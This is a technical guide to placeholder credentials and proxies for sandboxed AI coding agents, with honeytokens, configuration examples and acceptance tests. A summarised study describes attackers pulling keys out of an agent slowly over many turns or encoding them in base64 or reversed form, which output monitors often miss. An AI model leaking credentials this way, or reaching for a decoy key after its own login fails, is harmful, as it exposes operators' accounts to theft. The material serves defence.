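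When a secret scanner blocks a commit that contains a placeholder, it can be a nuisance, but it also keeps a file that would fail in production out of the repository. To keep developers from getting used to dismissing the warning, the operator can add a separate scanner rule that matches the placeholder's marker, such as the word `PLACEHOLDER`, and shows its own message: "This file contains a sandbox placeholder and won't work in production."

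A sealed secret in a committed file contains the real key in encrypted form, so every copy carries the risks of replay and private-key theft described earlier. It needs the same response as a leaked key but is less likely to get it. Scanners that search for key formats miss it because it is a block of base64 without a known prefix, and a developer may reasonably assume that encrypted text is safe to publish.

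OpenClaw's placeholder avoids most of this. It looks like `oc-sent-v2.<ciphertext>.end` and contains the encrypted secret, but OpenClaw ties it to a single running process, and the proxy accepts it only during the run it was issued for. A copy found in a repository a month later should therefore be useless. A scanner can also detect the placeholder by its fixed prefix and suffix.

### Placeholders that raise an alarm

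A honeytoken is a fake credential planted to raise an alarm when used. A placeholder is already a fake credential in a place that attackers search, so an operator can get some of the same benefit with little extra work. If the proxy sees a GitHub placeholder on its way to an unknown server, either a program is misconfigured or someone is trying to steal the key. NVIDIA's OpenShell rejects such a request and records a security finding.

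The proxy can't detect a surrogate used in requests that bypass it. If a thief takes a surrogate from a log and tries it on GitHub, GitHub returns a 401 and doesn't notify the operator. To get an alert, the operator needs a credential that the service recognises. With Amazon's cloud, for example, they can create a real access key for an account with no permissions and set up an alert for when its use appears in Amazon's activity log.

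In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested a setup that put honeytokens only in the text the model reads and kept the real credentials with the software that runs the agent's tools. An alarm went off when a honeytoken appeared in the model's output. Placeholders in a sandbox with a proxy are in the same position as these honeytokens.

To make convincing fake keys, they counted how often each character followed another in real keys of a given format. They added random noise to the counts so that no single real key could influence the result much, then generated new strings from them. They set the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless outputs, a method called conformal calibration, so the operator doesn't have to choose one by hand.

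They also gave a simple formula for the chance of an alarm. If the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, and an attacker who can't tell them apart steals one at random, then:

```
chance of an alarm = k / (m + k) × (1 − miss rate)
```

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detection is about 50% when there is one honeytoken beside one real key, and 89% when there are nine. It rises to 99% if every credential the agent can see is a honeytoken, which is the best case for a sandbox where the agent holds only placeholders and the operator monitors all of them.

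The results depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Test | Attacks detected by honeytokens | False alarms | Another method on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of scenarios, one leaked honeytoken | 99% | None (precision 1.00) | Not given |
| Single-turn attacks from public collections | 30% | 0.00 | A filter on incoming text detected 60%, with 15% false alarms |
| 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, with slow leaks | 6% | 0.00 | A running total of estimated leakage detected 90% |

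The 6% is three out of 50 conversations in which the attacker extracted a little of a honeytoken in each of four to eight turns, so no single reply contained the whole token. The method that caught 45 of the 50 adds up a learned estimate of how much each reply gives away. In the single-turn tests, Chauhan and Revankar found that detectors that read the output text did worse when the attacker had the model encode the key, for instance in base64 or backwards. A proxy that searches for placeholders has the same weakness.

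Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary. They wrote the 50 conversations themselves, and the 99% comes from a small set of scenarios. Their system doesn't examine the arguments that an agent passes to its tools. They call this a severe blind spot because most agents use credentials in those arguments. For example, an agent that sends a key to an attacker with `curl` puts the key in such an argument. The proxy covers part of this gap if the request goes through it. The experiment is stronger evidence that honeytokens rarely raise false alarms than that they catch most thefts.

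The formula also assumes that the attacker can't tell which credential is real, but a sandbox contains many hints. A variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN` that `gh` reads is obviously the one in use, and an attacker can fetch it by name and ignore a decoy called `GITHUB_TOKEN_OLD`. A decoy therefore mainly catches attackers who copy the whole environment. If the token format includes a checksum, the decoy's should be correct, because attackers can run the same test as scanners. For an ordinary GitHub surrogate, the wrong checksum recommended earlier is still better.

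Ordinary activity can trigger a honeytoken, so the operator should prevent the predictable false alarms:

- Agents quote their environment to the model provider all the time. An alarm on outgoing requests should ignore bodies sent to the provider and to the operator's own trace store.
- Client libraries pick up some variables by themselves. An Amazon honeytoken in `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` will go off whenever a program in the sandbox uses Amazon's library, so it belongs in a variable or file that no program reads.
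- A scanner that tries suspected keys will set off the honeytoken when it finds one, so the operator should exclude those particular values from the scan.
- An agent whose login has failed may look for another key and try the decoy without any attacker being involved. The alert is a reason to read the session's transcript before treating the event as an attack.

Using a live honeytoken as the working placeholder is also unwise. If a client bypasses the proxy, the service will accept the honeytoken as a valid login to the wrong account. The program may then report missing files or permissions, which is harder to diagnose than a 401. Using a different honeytoken for each session lets the operator trace an alert to the agent that leaked the token.

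### Making the failure easy to recognise

A placeholder should carry a mark that people and software can recognise wherever it ends up, such as `openshell:resolve:env:`, `vlk_placeholder_` or the word `PLACEHOLDER` inside a surrogate. The build process can then search for a list of these marks and stop any deployment that contains one. The search should also cover the finished package, because build tools often copy variables into the files they produce. NVIDIA's NemoClaw checks for the opposite mistake, a real key where a placeholder belongs. During setup, it searches the sandbox for the raw key of the selected web search service and won't report the sandbox as ready if it finds one.

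Varlock's placeholder addresses use the reserved ending `.invalid`, so if one reaches production, the name lookup fails immediately and the program sends nothing. An invented address at an ordinary domain might belong to a stranger, who would receive whatever the program sends. However, a proxy rule for the real host doesn't match a request to a `.invalid` address. If an agent needs to use a secret address, such as a Slack webhook whose path acts as the password, the operator should keep the real host and put the placeholder in the path.

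Placeholders should expire with the session, but the proxy should keep a record of them, such as a hash of each one stored with the secret's name and the session's end date. The proxy can then distinguish an expired placeholder from a misspelled one and include the session's end date in the error message. Someone who finds a `ghp_` string in a log can also hash it and look it up to learn within a minute whether it is a placeholder or a real token that they need to revoke.

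The proxy's error should make clear that the request never reached the service, since that is what a 401 gets wrong. The text below, for a request to an unlisted host, would work for both a person and a model:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
X-Credential-Proxy: host-not-permitted

The credential proxy stopped this request before it reached
uploads.example.com. GITHUB_TOKEN holds a placeholder, and the proxy
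may not send the real token to this host. Do not ask the user for
another token. Report this message to the operator.
```

The header lets a program distinguish the proxy's 403 from the service's own. A model that reads only "403 Forbidden" might ask the user for a better token, so the message includes an instruction not to. The message gives the secret's name but not the placeholder. It also doesn't list the permitted hosts, because a prompt-injected agent could use that list to choose its next target.

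## Choosing and testing placeholders for one agent

An agent with several credentials usually needs several kinds of placeholder, because client libraries differ in how they check and send keys. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a private GitHub repository called `example/shop` in a Linux container. It needs a key for Anthropic's models, a GitHub token for the API and git, and two Slack tokens so that colleagues can give it tasks. It also needs a client secret for a supplier's OAuth login and AWS keys to upload finished builds to S3.

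The operator in this example uses Varlock because its configuration file lets them choose each placeholder and where the swap may happen. In that file, `yourPreferredPlugin()` stands for whatever function fetches the real secret from a password manager.

According to Varlock's *Running the proxy*, the proxy listens on a local port and doesn't require clients to log in. Another program that reached the port might be able to use a guessed placeholder. Every placeholder that the proxy searches for should therefore contain 128 random bits, which takes 22 random letters and digits. If the proxy adds the credential without searching for a placeholder, the placeholder needs no random characters.

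### The model provider's key

```
# @proxy(domain="api.anthropic.com", substituteIn=["header:x-api-key"])
# @placeholder=sk-ant-api03-PLACEHOLDER<22 random letters and digits>
ANTHROPIC_API_KEY=yourPreferredPlugin()
```

Anthropic's libraries need a non-empty key, and an agent program may check the key's format when it starts. For that case, Varlock suggests `sk-ant-api03-` followed by zeros. The placeholder here keeps the prefix but replaces the zeros with a readable word and random characters, so nobody can guess it from the documentation.

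The rule lets the proxy swap the placeholder for the real key only in `x-api-key`, the header that carries Anthropic's API keys. If the agent prints its environment, the proxy leaves the placeholder in the conversation unchanged. If the placeholder arrives damaged, the proxy forwards it, Anthropic returns a 401, and the agent stops because it can't call its model.

The second-best option is a fixed dummy value with a proxy that overwrites it with the real key. In Docker's sandboxes, the only configuration needed is the command `sbx secret set anthropic`, and the variable contains `proxy-managed`. That value needs no random bits and can't turn into the real key inside a transcript, so it is the better choice for anyone who already runs agents in Docker's sandboxes.

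### A GitHub token for the API and for git

GitHub's `gh` tool sends its token to `api.github.com` in an `Authorization` header. Git sends its token to `github.com` with HTTP Basic authentication, which hides the placeholder in base64. The two uses need different rules:

```
# @proxy(domain="api.github.com", substituteIn=["header:authorization"])
GITHUB_TOKEN=yourPreferredPlugin()

# @proxy(domain="github.com", path="/example/shop.git/**", transform={
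#   scheme="http-basic", username=$GIT_USER,
# })
GIT_PASSWORD=yourPreferredPlugin()

# @sensitive=false
GIT_USER=x-access-token
```

They also need different variables, because Varlock blocks any request that contains the placeholder of a secret the proxy uses to build a Basic header. If `GITHUB_TOKEN` were used for both, the proxy would block every call from `gh`. With separate variables, the operator can create two real tokens, one that can only push code to this repository and one that can only manage its pull requests.

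Neither client checks the token's format, so `GITHUB_TOKEN` can keep Varlock's generic placeholder, which begins with `vlk_placeholder_GITHUB_TOKEN_` and works like a named reference with a unique ending. Varlock guarantees that each placeholder is unique but doesn't specify how much randomness it contains, so the operator should check the ending and, if it is short, write a longer one with `@placeholder`. The second choice is a surrogate with GitHub's prefix, but it causes false alarms in secret scanners, so it is worth using only if some program in the container checks for that prefix.

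If the `GITHUB_TOKEN` placeholder is not resolved, GitHub returns a 401. Git has no placeholder to resolve, but its request can fail to match the rule, for example if the repository's address lacks the `.git` that the rule's path requires. Git then tries to ask for a user name and may wait forever, so the operator should set `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT=0` to make it fail at once.

Other products need less configuration. Docker's `sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'` covers both hosts. NVIDIA's built-in GitHub profile for OpenShell also ties the token to both, and needs only one variable because the proxy decodes the Basic header. The command-line tool fnox suits only the API half because it doesn't accept request bodies sent in chunks, which is how git sends any push larger than about 1 MB by default.

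### Slack's bot and app tokens

```
# @proxy(domain="slack.com", path="/api/**", substituteIn=["header:authorization"])
# @placeholder=xoxb-PLACEHOLDER<22 random letters and digits>
SLACK_BOT_TOKEN=yourPreferredPlugin()

# @proxy(domain="slack.com", path="/api/apps.connections.open",
#   substituteIn=["header:authorization"])
# @placeholder=xapp-PLACEHOLDER<22 other random letters and digits>
SLACK_APP_TOKEN=yourPreferredPlugin()
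```

Ussery (2026) confirms in *Bot and user tokens explained* that Slack's bot tokens begin with `xoxb-`, the prefix that probably caused the named reference to fail in NemoClaw. Slack's *Using Socket Mode* shows an app-level token beginning with `xapp-`. The app uses this token to request a WebSocket address through `apps.connections.open`, so the second rule limits the token to that one path.

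Varlock recommends strict mode, in which the proxy blocks every host that has no rule, but this mode blocks Slack's WebSocket. Adding a rule for the WebSocket's host doesn't help because, according to Varlock, the proxy can't carry WebSockets to a host that has a rule. The operator has to use the default permissive mode, in which traffic to hosts without a rule passes through untouched, and restrict the destinations with a firewall around the proxy. The Slack tokens remain protected because neither travels over the WebSocket.

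The runner-up is OpenShell's alias, `xoxb-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`. It needs no random bits because only a sandbox with the Slack credential attached can use it. OpenShell also supports WebSockets. The alias is the better choice for an operator who needs strict control of destinations. OpenShell rejects an alias it can't resolve, whereas Varlock forwards an unknown placeholder to Slack, which refuses it. Slack reports a failed login with status 200 and `"ok": false` in the reply, so a program that checks only the status code will miss the failure.

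The operator should also check how the Slack library finds the proxy. Slack's Python library reads the usual proxy variables, but its JavaScript library needs a proxy setting in the code and would otherwise try to contact Slack directly.

### The OAuth client secret

```
# @proxy(domain="api.example.com", path="/oauth/token", method=[POST],
#   substituteIn=["body:client_secret"])
CLIENT_SECRET=yourPreferredPlugin()
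```

OAuth libraries typically check only that the secret isn't empty, so Varlock's generic placeholder is enough. Form encoding doesn't change its letters, digits and underscores. Varlock's example also lets the proxy swap the placeholder for the secret in headers, which this supplier doesn't need. If the proxy can't parse the body, or finds the placeholder in another field, it rejects the request. If the path in the rule is wrong, the supplier receives the placeholder and usually returns `invalid_client`.

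The supplier's reply contains a real access token, which Varlock has no reason to hide because it isn't in the configuration. The runner-up avoids this by moving the whole login out of the container. NVIDIA lets OpenShell's gateway, the service that stores the credentials, exchange the client secret for an access token and renew it:

```
openshell provider refresh configure my-supplier \
  --credential-key SUPPLIER_ACCESS_TOKEN \
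  --strategy oauth2-client-credentials \
  --material client_id="$CLIENT_ID" \
  --secret-material-env client_secret=CLIENT_SECRET
```

The agent then holds a placeholder for the access token and never handles the client secret in any form. This is safer, but it works only if the supplier's library accepts a ready-made access token. In this example, the library always logs in by itself.

### AWS keys, where the proxy signs

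AWS never receives the secret key, so the proxy has to sign each request again with the real keys. The placeholder values in the container only let the AWS library build a request. Varlock reads the region and service from the credential scope in the library's `Authorization` header, such as `20261007/eu-west-1/s3/aws4_request`.

```
# @proxy(domain="example-builds.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com", transform={
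#   scheme="aws-sigv4", keyId=$AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID,
#   allowedServices=[s3], allowedRegions=[eu-west-1],
# })
AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=yourPreferredPlugin()

# @sensitive
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=yourPreferredPlugin()
```

The file also has to load the plugin with `@plugin(@varlock/aws-sigv4-plugin)` at the top. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* uses the domain `*.amazonaws.com` in its example, which would let the proxy sign an upload to any bucket, including an attacker's. The dummy values don't prevent this, because the proxy signs requests regardless of the signature they arrive with.

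NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes the same arrangement for OpenShell, which takes the region from the host name instead. Its instructions set both AWS variables to `placeholder`, so the client clearly checks only that each has a value. LangChain's *aws_auth* describes a LangSmith sandbox rule that can sign requests with an AWS role, whose temporary credentials LangSmith renews.

Uploads cause most of the trouble, because AWS libraries can protect the body of a request in several ways:

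| What the library sends | Varlock | OpenShell, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the whole body | Signs again | Signs again, up to 10 MiB |
| A marker that leaves the body unsigned | Signs again | Signs again |
| An unsigned stream with a checksum at the end | Blocks it | Signs the headers and streams the body |
| A stream with a signature for each chunk | Blocks it | Doesn't support it |
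| A pre-signed URL | Blocks it | Not described |

Current AWS libraries often stream S3 uploads. Varlock advises setting the checksum option to `WHEN_REQUIRED`, which prevents this. For chunk signatures, NVIDIA suggests a mode that signs only the headers. After an upload, the operator should download the file and compare it with the original, because the library's chunk markers may still be in the body. Aembit's proxy replaces each chunk's signature as the file passes through.

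A request that sends the placeholder key to S3 without going through the proxy fails with S3's `InvalidAccessKeyId` error. If the proxy can't handle an upload, the next best option is to put real temporary AWS credentials, limited to one bucket, in the container.

Varlock's guard against stray signing secrets creates one more problem. It blocks a request that contains the placeholder for `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` anywhere, and agents quote their environment to the model provider. Taken literally, this would block every model call after the agent first printed its variables. The operator can avoid it by starting the agent with a different dummy value and without the two git variables, which the agent's programs don't use:

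```
varlock proxy run -- env -u GIT_USER -u GIT_PASSWORD \
  AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=placeholder \
  AWS_REQUEST_CHECKSUM_CALCULATION=WHEN_REQUIRED claude
```

### The four forms compared

| | Fixed dummy value | Named reference | Format-preserving surrogate | Sealed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Can be any text the client accepts, but the proxy must know how the service takes its key | Fails a check for a service's prefix | Passes checks for prefix, length and characters | Fails most format checks and often needs a special client or helper |
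| Collision | None, because the proxy ignores the text | Valid references can appear in documentation or planted text | Negligible with 128 random bits, but a person can enter the same value twice | Negligible |
| Guessability | Irrelevant, but any caller the proxy accepts can use the credential | Easy, so the proxy must identify the caller | Infeasible with 128 random bits | Infeasible, but a stolen copy may work through the proxy |
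| Use outside the proxy | The login fails, and the text is easy to recognise | The login fails, and the text reveals which secret exists | The login fails, and the value looks like an expired or leaked key | The login fails, but the copy contains the encrypted key |
| What the proxy must store | The real secret and a rule for each host | The real secret under its name | The real secret and a table of surrogates | One private key |

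For another credential, an operator can use the first form from the left that both the client and the proxy support. A fixed dummy value comes first because it has the fewest ways to fail. Sealed secrets come last because they suit a proxy that can't keep its own store, and this one can.

### Seven acceptance tests

An operator should decide the expected result of each test in advance and include calls that should succeed as well as calls that should fail, as Kenney and colleagues did when they tested Corvic's vault. Several of these tests send a real key somewhere harmful if the proxy is faulty, so the operator should use disposable credentials with almost no permissions.

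The fourth test needs a server that the operator controls, here `probe.example.net`, with a public TLS certificate and a log of incoming requests. The first five run inside a proxied session, which the operator gets by replacing `claude` with `bash` in the start command:

```
# 1. Print the environment
env | sort > evidence/environment.txt

# 2. Start each client offline
unshare -rn python -c 'import anthropic; anthropic.Anthropic().models.list()'
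unshare -rn python slack_listener.py
unshare -rn aws s3 ls s3://example-builds

# 3. Make one authenticated call with each credential
curl -s -H "x-api-key: $ANTHROPIC_API_KEY" \
  -H "anthropic-version: 2023-06-01" https://api.anthropic.com/v1/models
gh api user
git push --dry-run origin HEAD:refs/heads/placeholder-test
curl -s -X POST -H "Authorization: Bearer $SLACK_BOT_TOKEN" \
  https://slack.com/api/auth.test
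curl -s -X POST -H "Authorization: Bearer $SLACK_APP_TOKEN" \
  https://slack.com/api/apps.connections.open
curl -s -d grant_type=client_credentials -d client_id=shop \
  -d "client_secret=$CLIENT_SECRET" https://api.example.com/oauth/token
aws s3 cp build.zip s3://example-builds/

# 4. Send a placeholder to a host that isn't permitted
curl -s -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN" https://probe.example.net/

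# 5. Put a placeholder in a request body
gh api repos/example/scratch/issues -f title=test -f body="$GITHUB_TOKEN"

# 6. After the session ends, use a value saved by test 1
curl -s -H "Authorization: Bearer <saved value>" https://api.github.com/user

# 7. On the host, search everything collected so far
python find_secrets.py real-keys.txt evidence/*
```

| Test | Expected result | Fault it exposes | What it misses |
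|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | A placeholder for every secret | A real key that nobody declared as a secret | Keys in files, keychains and other processes |
| 2. Offline start | A connection error, with no complaint about the key | A client-side format check | Checks that run later, such as at token renewal |
| 3. Authenticated call | A valid reply from each service | A wrong host, path or header, or a client that bypasses the proxy | Clients and endpoints that the test didn't use |
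| 4. Wrong host | The probe's log contains the placeholder, or no request arrived | A proxy that swaps on every host | A permitted host that passes the key on |
| 5. Request body | The issue contains the placeholder when viewed in a browser | Replacement throughout the body | Other headers and other services |
| 6. Ended session | A 401 from GitHub | A real token in the variable | Real access tokens that the agent obtained |
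| 7. Search | No output | A real key in a log, reply or transcript | Altered copies that the script doesn't know |

The first test could wrongly pass if the operator ran `varlock proxy run -- env > environment.txt` from outside the session. Varlock removes the real values it knows about when a command's output goes to a file or another program, so the redaction could hide a real key that the agent can read. The command above avoids this by writing the file from inside the session, where Varlock doesn't redact output. It also catches any key in the operator's own shell that the configuration file doesn't mention, since Varlock passes such variables on unchanged. According to Varlock, running `varlock proxy rules` before the test lists which secrets the agent will receive as placeholders and which as real values.

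The second test runs the program without a network, using `unshare -rn` on Linux systems that allow it. A connection error is a pass, because it means the client accepted the key and tried to use it. The operator needs some sign that the program tried to connect, so silence isn't a pass. OpenClaw, for example, skipped its Slack channel without an error.

For the third test, the operator should also run the programs the agent will use, since `curl` works in cases where they don't. Older versions of Node.js can bypass the proxy, and Go programs such as `gh` reject the proxy's certificate on a Mac but not on Linux, according to Varlock. The git command has to be a push, because a read would succeed even with a token that can't write. With `--dry-run`, git logs in but doesn't change anything. The AWS upload should be larger than 10 MiB if the agent's real builds are.

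A useful control is to repeat the calls with a nonsense value in each variable. The Anthropic, `gh`, Slack and OAuth calls should fail, but the git and AWS calls should still work because the proxy ignores the client's credentials.

In the fourth test, the receiving server's log matters because the terminal may not reveal a leak. If the proxy wrongly inserts the real token and the server repeats it, a proxy that cleans replies could turn it back into the placeholder. In strict mode, or with a firewall, the request shouldn't reach the server. If OpenShell's network policy allows the probe's host, OpenShell should return a 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`.

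The operator should also test a redirect. They can make a permitted host, such as the supplier's test endpoint, redirect to the probe, then call that host with `curl --location-trusted`, which sends the `Authorization` header to the new address as well. The probe should again receive only the placeholder.

The fifth test also has to check its result without going through the proxy, which is why it uses a browser. Afterwards, `varlock proxy audit` should list a `skipped-placeholder` event for `GITHUB_TOKEN`. To test the OAuth secret, the operator can repeat the login with the placeholder in both `client_id` and `client_secret`, which should produce a 403. They should also ask the agent to print its environment and then answer an ordinary question. If it fails to answer the question, a guarded placeholder is still in its variables.

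Sending the saved value straight to GitHub shows that it is useless without the proxy, but the operator should also try it in a new session. A value that the proxy generated for one session should fail there. A value written by hand with `@placeholder` will still work because it is the same in every session, and anyone who can read the configuration file knows it. A saved OAuth access token will work from any machine until it expires. This exposure is expected when the agent's library is allowed to log in, and the reply's `expires_in` field gives its duration.

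### Searching for altered copies of a key

A plain text search finds only exact copies of a key. The script below also looks for reversed, hexadecimal and base64 copies, and for any ten-character fragment. It encodes the key in base64 three ways because the output depends on how many bytes come before the key.

```python
import base64, sys
from pathlib import Path

def forms(secret):
    raw = secret.encode()
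    yield "plain", secret
    yield "reversed", secret[::-1]
    yield "hex", raw.hex()
    for pad, skip in ((0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 3)):
        code = base64.b64encode(b"x" * pad + raw).decode()
        yield "base64", code[skip:(pad + len(raw)) * 8 // 6]

for secret in Path(sys.argv[1]).read_text().split():
    for name in sys.argv[2:]:
        text = Path(name).read_text(errors="ignore")
        for label, form in forms(secret):
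            if any(form[i:i + 10] in text for i in range(len(form) - 9)):
                print(name, label)
```

The script prints the file name and the kind of copy, but never the key. `real-keys.txt` must stay outside the container and should list each key without its public prefix, because the placeholder has the same prefix. The `evidence` folder should include the agent's transcript, the replies from the third test, the clients' debug logs and the output of `varlock proxy audit --format json`. To test the script, the operator can add a file with a base64 copy of one key and confirm that the script reports it.

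The script won't find a key that is encrypted, inside a compressed file or written with spaces between its letters. It also can't search logs that the model provider or another service keeps.

Replies need a separate test, because a service that repeats a key can change its form on the way. The operator adds a temporary rule that lets a throwaway secret, `ECHO_TEST`, go to `httpbin.org`, a public service that repeats requests to their sender:

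```
curl -s -H "Authorization: Bearer $ECHO_TEST" https://httpbin.org/headers
curl -s --compressed -H "Authorization: Bearer $ECHO_TEST" https://httpbin.org/gzip
```

With Varlock, the first command should print the placeholder, because the proxy finds the key in the reply and replaces it. The second should print the real value, because Varlock passes compressed replies through without searching them. The program in the container controls whether it requests compression. With OpenShell, both commands should print the real value, since NVIDIA states that its proxy doesn't rewrite replies.

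The operator then deletes the rule and checks the permitted hosts for all the agent's real credentials, looking for any endpoint that returns request headers, such as in a debugging page or a detailed error message. If one exists, the operator should block its path or, if that isn't possible, use a key for that service whose exposure would do little harm.
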